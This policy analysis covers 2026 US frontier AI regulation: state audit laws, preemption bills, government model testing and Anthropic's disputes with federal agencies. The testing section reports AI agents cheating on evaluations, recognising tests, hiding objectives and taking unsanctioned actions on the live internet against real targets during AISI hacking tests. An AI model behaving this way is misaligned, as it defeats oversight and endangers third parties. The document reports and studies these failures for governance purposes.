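Suppose two hypothetical companies receive their first Illinois audit in 2028. Company A made 20 specific promises and kept 18. Company B made 10 vague ones, such as to "consider outside testing as appropriate", and kept them all. Even if A did far more to make its models safe, the auditor may have to report material deviations at A and full compliance at B, and a customer who reads only those summaries would choose B.

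A's lawyers would then have a good reason to delete the two broken promises before the next audit. SB 315 allows this as long as A publishes and justifies the change. SB 53 already gives developers an incentive to be vague, and a yearly audit adds to it because someone will look for broken promises and publish the result. Frameworks have not clearly become vaguer under SB 53, but that law doesn't require audits.

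Supporters of audits can reply that anyone who reads a framework can see that a promise is vague, but usually can't tell from it whether the company has broken that promise. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, The Midas Project had to rely on what OpenAI published. An auditor could have asked to see which safeguards OpenAI had used inside the company, and when. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended.

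This is a good argument for auditing companies that have made specific promises, but a weaker one for auditing companies whose frameworks contain little to check. An Illinois auditor must also report on internal controls and governance, however, so it could criticise a weak control even if the company had broken no promise. Auditors may be reluctant to do this to a paying client. Minimum safeguards set by legislators would be more reliable, but neither Illinois nor California has set any.

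### The federal campaign against state laws

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the proposal from a budget bill. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

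President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so the order instead directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and it barred states with such laws from some of the funding in a $42.5 billion broadband programme.

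The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but much of the other work was late. Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* describes the Commerce Department's evaluation and related work at two other agencies as stalled. In July, one of those agencies, the FTC, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

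Colorado has also been the main legal battleground. Its 2024 AI Act applied to high-risk uses of AI, such as in employment, and not specifically to frontier models. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. The state replaced the law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. The lawsuits may have helped weaken the law, but they did not show that the federal government would have won. At the end of November, no court had yet ruled on the task force's or the FTC's legal theory.

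A frontier developer can't learn much from this about New York or Illinois. The executive order has put pressure on states, but only a statute passed by Congress could settle the question.

### The bills before Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined strict federal duties with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

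The audits were much tougher than those in Illinois, but most of the response focused on the ban. Unions and consumer groups opposed it, while two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

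The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which the two sponsors introduced in July. It would create an under secretary of commerce to license the auditors and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

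On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws remain in force. This approach is called floor preemption because the federal law sets a minimum instead of a single standard. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

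On the same day as Trahan's summary, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. It too is "a floor – not a ceiling", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

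| Measure | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws | Removed from the budget bill in July 2025; a second attempt in the defence bill failed |
| Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal funds | In force; no known ruling on its legal theory |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Would bar new state duties on three subjects | In a House committee |
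| FRONTIER Act, revised | Would override only weaker state laws | Summary published; no bill text |
| SAFE AI Act | Would allow stronger state laws | Outline published; no bill text |
| Senate proposal by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Would block enforcement of state laws on certain risks | Under negotiation in September; no known bill text |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Private draft, shared with members of Congress |

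A federal floor would reduce the risk that a company prepares for a state law that is later preempted, but it would raise the question of which law is stronger. Suppose Congress required audits every six months and kept the reports confidential. Illinois's audits would be less frequent, but the public could read the results. A company might argue that the federal law was more protective and had replaced the Illinois one, and the courts could take years to decide.

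The Senate negotiators were considering a different approach that would require developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This would avoid the main weakness of the Illinois audit, because a company could not meet the standard by promising little. But it would leave companies unsure what counts as "reasonable" until officials or judges had decided some cases.

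Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so floor preemption now looks more likely than a ban on state laws. But overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto would require many Republican votes in both chambers. In September Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI because existing powers were adequate.

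States may therefore move first. In California, a report of 18 November proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors for AI developers. These are only recommendations for now, but they go well beyond SB 53. State rules like these would survive if federal law set a minimum standard, but might not if it banned state AI rules.

### Arguments over a patchwork of state laws

Technology companies want a single national standard because they fear having to follow dozens of different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the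 group expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate therefore provides very little information about what companies spend to comply with state laws.

At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that some states require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the collection of the personal information that companies could use to do so. He also warned that differing rules are especially expensive for small businesses, which might leave some states altogether (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

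These problems affect AI regulation as a whole but hardly apply to frontier safety laws. The three state laws share nearly identical definitions and requirements, and their heaviest duties apply only to large developers. Where the laws differ, a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

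The conflict could still get worse if a fourth state required auditors to publish details that another state lets companies redact, or defined a frontier model differently. Some supporters of preemption want Congress to act soon because the longer it waits, the more state laws it would have to displace.

Opponents of preemption argue that states can test different rules and act faster than Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He objected to a three-year federal ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which would leave Congress to regulate much of what the frontier laws cover.

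The history of audit requirements partly supports the case for letting states experiment. California and New York dropped them, Illinois adopted them, and the main House bills now include some form of outside check. But Illinois has not yet audited anyone, so if Congress acts in 2027, it will copy an idea from the states without knowing whether it works. The bigger advantage of state laws so far has been speed, since there is still no federal law.

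### OpenAI's change of position and the companies' spending

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and was slow to support SB 53, but its position had changed by the time the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". If enough states passed much the same law, companies would get a common rule without Congress. In August OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53.

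This may reflect a real change of mind, particularly after the Hugging Face attack, but reverse federalism also suits OpenAI. Congress had twice refused to block state laws, so similar state laws were the closest available substitute for a national law. The common framework is much less demanding than SB 1047. By supporting it, OpenAI can encourage other states to copy a law it already has to follow instead of writing a stricter one.

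Companies have spent heavily on AI politics. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, EPIC's director, Butler (2025), wrote that AI companies had put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into political action committees in 2025. He opposes preemption and gives no breakdown, so the figure is best treated as rough. One such group, Leading the Future, opposes a patchwork of state laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

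The companies therefore do not lobby as a single group, and money has not decided the outcome so far. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. In one midterm exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

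### Whether developers follow the strictest rule or wait

Developers have good reasons to follow the strictest state's rules in all the documents they publish. A framework on a company's website is the same in every state, and writing a second version for states with weaker laws would save almost nothing. California, New York and Illinois also account for about 40 percent of the US AI market, by their lawmakers' estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a single compliance framework for all states.

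Audits are different because they are expensive and still a year away. A company might prefer to wait and see whether Congress replaces the Illinois requirement. Suppose that preparing now costs $4 million, while preparing at the last minute costs $10 million. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the company sees more than a 60 percent chance that the requirement will disappear:

(1 − 0.6) × $10 million = $4 million

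The figures are invented, but even a company that expects preemption has reason not to wait. The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft all include some kind of outside check, so a federal law would probably change the audit requirement rather than abolish it. The six companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois requires them. They could use the same firms in 2028 if those firms meet the state's rules on competence and independence.

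The uncertainty is more likely to affect what companies promise than whether they hire an auditor. Access logs and test records will be useful under any of the proposed laws. A specific new safety commitment is riskier, because an auditor in Illinois may later check it and a federal law may not require it. A cautious company could therefore prepare thoroughly for audits while keeping its framework close to the legal minimum until Congress decides.

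## Government testing of frontier models

An auditor in Illinois will mainly check whether a company has followed its own framework. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are small government teams that test the models themselves, often before public release. They check what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network, but neither can keep a model off the market. In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

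### How the two institutes get access

No British law requires developers to hand over their models, so AISI relies on agreements. It lists "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. AISI has tested models before release since early 2024. According to its *Incident Report*, its testers work under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some of the model's safety filters switched off. This lets them measure what the model could do for someone who got around the filters. AISI publishes many of its findings.

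CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI can run tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By May, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models still unreleased.

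NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so after a bad result the developer decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway.

The American public now learns little about these results. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News in November 2026. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and no permanent director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months.

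Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to the White House's science and cybersecurity chiefs. Critics worry that political staff could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others hope the move will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. A developer with a bad test result might face more pressure from the White House, but it would also know which officials to lobby.

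### The US framework for testing hacking abilities

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, which is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, several agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests and design a framework with the companies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then:

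- ask the government whether a model under development would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

Participation is voluntary for developers. The order imposes duties only on government agencies and rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or permit. If the NSA designates a model, the developer doesn't have to submit it or wait for the results.

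The administration had considered going further. Before a draft of the order appeared in May, some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft already excluded licensing but allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

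The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its other partners, which may be long before the public gets it. For instance, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. If the framework had existed then, the government's head start would have ended when the first outside organisations received the model.

The agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House didn't publish it. An official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast [things] to everyone" just because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

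The threshold for a covered model is classified too, so developers have limited ability to challenge a designation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Another legal analysis, on Mondaq, suggests that participation may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

The secrecy also makes it hard to hold companies to their promises. A developer can commit to government testing in its safety framework, but outsiders can't see which models it submitted, what the testers found or whether the testing changed anything. There are good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but there seems to be less reason to hide the confidentiality rules or how long testers have access.

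### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI had early access to it, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden "flag". At the harder levels, AISI averaged each model's results over five runs, using up to 50 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

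These challenges test separate skills, while a real attack combines many of them. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so the results may understate what an attacker using more tokens could achieve.

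Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control technology. AISI cautioned that this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at industrial attacks, because it got stuck in the IT parts of the network.

Both simulations were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them. AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

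Ten attempts is also a very small sample. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If both versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of at least three successes could appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

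#### Whether the tests changed a release

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model, before AISI published its results. AISI may have shared its findings privately in time to influence that decision, but neither organisation is known to have said so. Anthropic's own tests could also explain the restriction. The documented effects of AISI's testing are its advice to organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, and its plans for harder simulations with active defences.

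OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger protections against misuse and unauthorised actions that the company added to GPT-6 Astra before release, but here too it isn't known whether AISI's tests prompted any of them. AISI published one of its main findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. It found that, in simulations, Astra carried out attacks through other organisations' software, without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

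OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both AISI's and OpenAI's results can be correct, because a model may behave well in ordinary coding and badly in a hacking exercise. Even if government testing did not change the release, it gave the public information about a problem that was missing from OpenAI's account.

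### Voluntary testing, mandatory testing and licensing

Tam notes that some bills before Congress would require evaluations before release. A government could require a test but let the developer release the model whatever the result. It could also require a licence, so that the developer could not release the model without approval.

| | Voluntary testing | Mandatory testing without power to block | Licensing |
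|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's incentive before the test | Take part if a good result is likely or a refusal would look bad | Fix problems that would be embarrassing if they became known | Fix anything that could prevent approval, or keep the model outside the licensing rules |
| Incentive during the test | Cooperate, but limit access that might reveal serious problems | Provide what the law requires and little more | Make the strongest case for approval and volunteer few doubts |
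| After a bad result | The developer decides | The developer decides, but officials know about the risk | No release until the agency is satisfied |
| Delay | Up to 30 days under the US framework; none if the developer refuses | The length of the test, if release has to wait for it | The test, the decision and any repeat tests |

The weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer with a worrying model has the most reason to stay away. Suppose a good result is worth $20 million to a company in customers' trust, and a bad one costs it $100 million. These figures are invented. A company that sees a 10 percent chance of a bad result gains by taking part:

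0.9 × $20 million − 0.1 × $100 million = $8 million

A company that sees a 30 percent chance loses $16 million on average:

0.7 × $20 million − 0.3 × $100 million = −$16 million

The second company would refuse testing unless refusing cost it more than $16 million, for example because customers or officials became suspicious. In practice, the leading American developers all have agreements with CAISI. Confidentiality may be one reason, since a bad result costs a company much less if it stays private. But confidentiality also removes the public pressure that might persuade the company to act on the result.

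Mandatory testing would stop companies from opting out, but it would probably change their behaviour only if the results became public. The Associated Press compares AI testing with American crash tests for cars, where government researchers publish the data and set national standards. A developer could still tune its model to a test it knew in advance, so testers would have to keep some tasks secret.

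Licensing is the only one of the three that would reliably stop a release. It would also help with the collective-action problem, because a careful developer would know that its rivals had to wait for approval too, at least in the same country. Its drawback is delay. For the earlier example of a model earning about $5.5 million a day, a 14-day wait would postpone $77 million in sales, a 30-day wait $164 million and a 90-day wait $493 million. These estimates are high, because a developer could run the government's tests alongside its own and would recover some of the sales later.

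An agency could easily take longer than planned to review a model, because officials would get the blame for approving a dangerous one, while few people would notice what they had lost through a slow decision. With a budget like CAISI's, the agency might also have too few testers to handle several models at once. A licence for public release wouldn't cover internal deployment, so a company could keep using an unapproved model on its own systems, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face could still happen.

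Mandatory tests with published summaries therefore seem a better next step than licensing. They would expose developers that ignore bad results, without making every release depend on tests that can still be badly wrong.

### How much a test can prove

A successful attack in a test shows that a model has an ability, but a failed attack doesn't show that the ability is absent. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply this to hidden objectives, which are goals that a model doesn't reveal. If a model hides such a goal during testing, its answers look the same as those of a model without one.

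Suppose testers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and their test would detect one half the time without ever raising a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5 percent:

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.053

If the model would always recognise the test and hide the objective, passing does not change the 10 percent chance that it has that objective. The testers may not know which of these situations they are in.

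There is evidence that models can recognise tests. OpenAI lists awareness of being evaluated as one limitation of its results for Astra. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent it had placed in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name and worked out who its human operator was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while deliberately performing badly makes it look safer.

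Testers can learn more by examining how a model reached its result than by checking the result alone. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that older tests would only check whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Seth and Sankarapu want governments to go further and get access to a model's internal workings as part of the existing voluntary agreements. In one experiment they cite, simple detectors that read a model's internal signals caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones. Outside evaluators usually don't have this access, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the method is not yet mature enough to rely on alone.

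Government testers could also use a developer's internal documents, such as training records and earlier test results, to check whether a problem had appeared before the developer prepared the model for outsiders. They would need a right to the original records, because a company that chooses what to submit can leave out bad results.

#### Results that age quickly

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would grow to about 2.4 times its starting length in half a year. An unchanged model can also do more if users give it more computing power, as AISI found when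 it raised the limits in its tests.

A rule that relies on a single test before release would therefore soon be using old evidence. With longer access, testers could repeat the tests after updates and check whether the developer had fixed the problems they found. CAISI's agreements already allow tests after release. But companies can end voluntary access, and governments can weaken their own testers by cutting budgets or losing staff. A law could guarantee access, but it would also have to fund the testing.

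#### Testing before internal deployment

The summer's incidents are a reason to test models before their developers use them internally. The US framework allows a developer to ask about a model under development, but the 30 days of access are tied to the date the developer releases the model to partners. A deadline before the first large-scale internal use would give testers a chance to find problems while fewer systems were at risk. AISI has already begun related work, trying to defeat the monitoring that companies use on their own models. The companies' proposals for embedded evaluators could give outsiders similar access, if the companies follow through on them.

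Early testing carries its own risks, because the AI agents being tested can act outside the test. From 25 to 28 July, agents in AISI's hacking tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI found 19 such instances across 122 attempts, according to its technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Some were directed at real people and organisations. These actions failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. It has since changed its test security and says more work remains.

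In October NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for preventing and handling such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they include a risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment. They also cover near misses, which California's reporting rules mostly leave out. A developer that followed the practices would assess a model well before release, but they are also voluntary.

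## The US government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026

The US scheme for testing models before release is voluntary, but federal officials have other ways to pressure developers, and in 2026 they used two against Anthropic. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to cut the company off from military business after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of its models. In June, the Commerce Department's use of export controls took Anthropic's newest models offline for almost three weeks. Both decisions depended more on officials' discretion than on any published safety rule, so Anthropic could hardly have planned for them.

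### The limits Anthropic refused to drop

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy than other customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used its models.

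In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into a general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, the day the company replaced its pledge to pause. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused two days after the meeting. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national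 security and the second implied that Claude was essential to it.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. His department wrote its four-page justification three days later. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Amodei (2026) explained to customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

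### The arguments on each side

Hegseth made the government's main argument when he wrote that the president and the American people should determine what the military does, and that Anthropic wanted a veto over its operations. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) made a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks that a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

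Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, his worry is understandable, because a commander can't wait for a company's approval during an attack. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted a role in operational decisions.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law has not caught up with AI's surveillance capabilities. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore offer little protection.

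He did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle, and thought they might be critical to national defence. But he considered current models too unreliable to select and engage targets without a human, and offered to work with the Pentagon to improve them. The weapons limit resembles a manufacturer's warning about its product, and it could end as models become more reliable. The surveillance limit is more of a political judgement, so the government has a better case for leaving it to Congress.

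Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. This makes it hard to accept that Anthropic was seeking a veto, because the military would have been free to go ahead without Anthropic.

### Two statutes and opposite rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under each go to a different court, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

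| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence purchases | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal purchases generally |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
| Main reason | Anthropic was not an adversary, and officials punished it for its speech | Anthropic could manipulate how Claude works, whatever its motives |
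| Early December | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. But she found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, without first giving it a chance to respond. The government's own conduct weakened its case. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also dropped its original claim that Anthropic could shut down or alter Claude during an operation. It argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version, although the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

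The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it didn't want to manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in September the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that they did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, arguing that a contractor that enforces its limits openly and honestly does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

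The majority's reasoning could affect more than military contracts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Developers use the same method to stop models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, even though Anthropic later resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In one incident that the government raised in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model with its usual safeguards. The majority's test does not clearly rule out treating every safety filter as a potential supply-chain risk, though the judges may not have intended that.

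On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision was known by early December. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still use it.

### What other developers accepted

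OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Hegseth's January policy required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted one. OpenAI and the Pentagon also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. As a competitor, he was also not a neutral judge of the deal. But a technical safeguard does differ from a contractual restriction, because it can block some requests while the contract still permits the use itself.

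Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised its concerns. But OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and trade groups including TechNet and CCIA also filed in its support. TechSpot reports that court documents showed OpenAI and other rivals were preparing to replace Anthropic in parts of the government.

This is another collective-action problem. If one developer refuses to support a military use and another agrees to, the first loses the contract and the military can still go ahead. Anthropic could therefore decide what it would take part in, but not how the government uses AI.

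### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two models it had just released, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. The order, an export control directive, covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026).

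Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared users could get around the models' safeguards. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 that block some cybersecurity questions and send them to a less capable model.

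Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary testing. The order ruled out using that process to create a mandatory licence, but the Commerce Department then imposed a licence requirement under export law. The directive had much the same effect as a power to block a release, because Anthropic could not serve only its American customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need to check their users' nationality.

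The government put similar pressure on other companies, including OpenAI, which it asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

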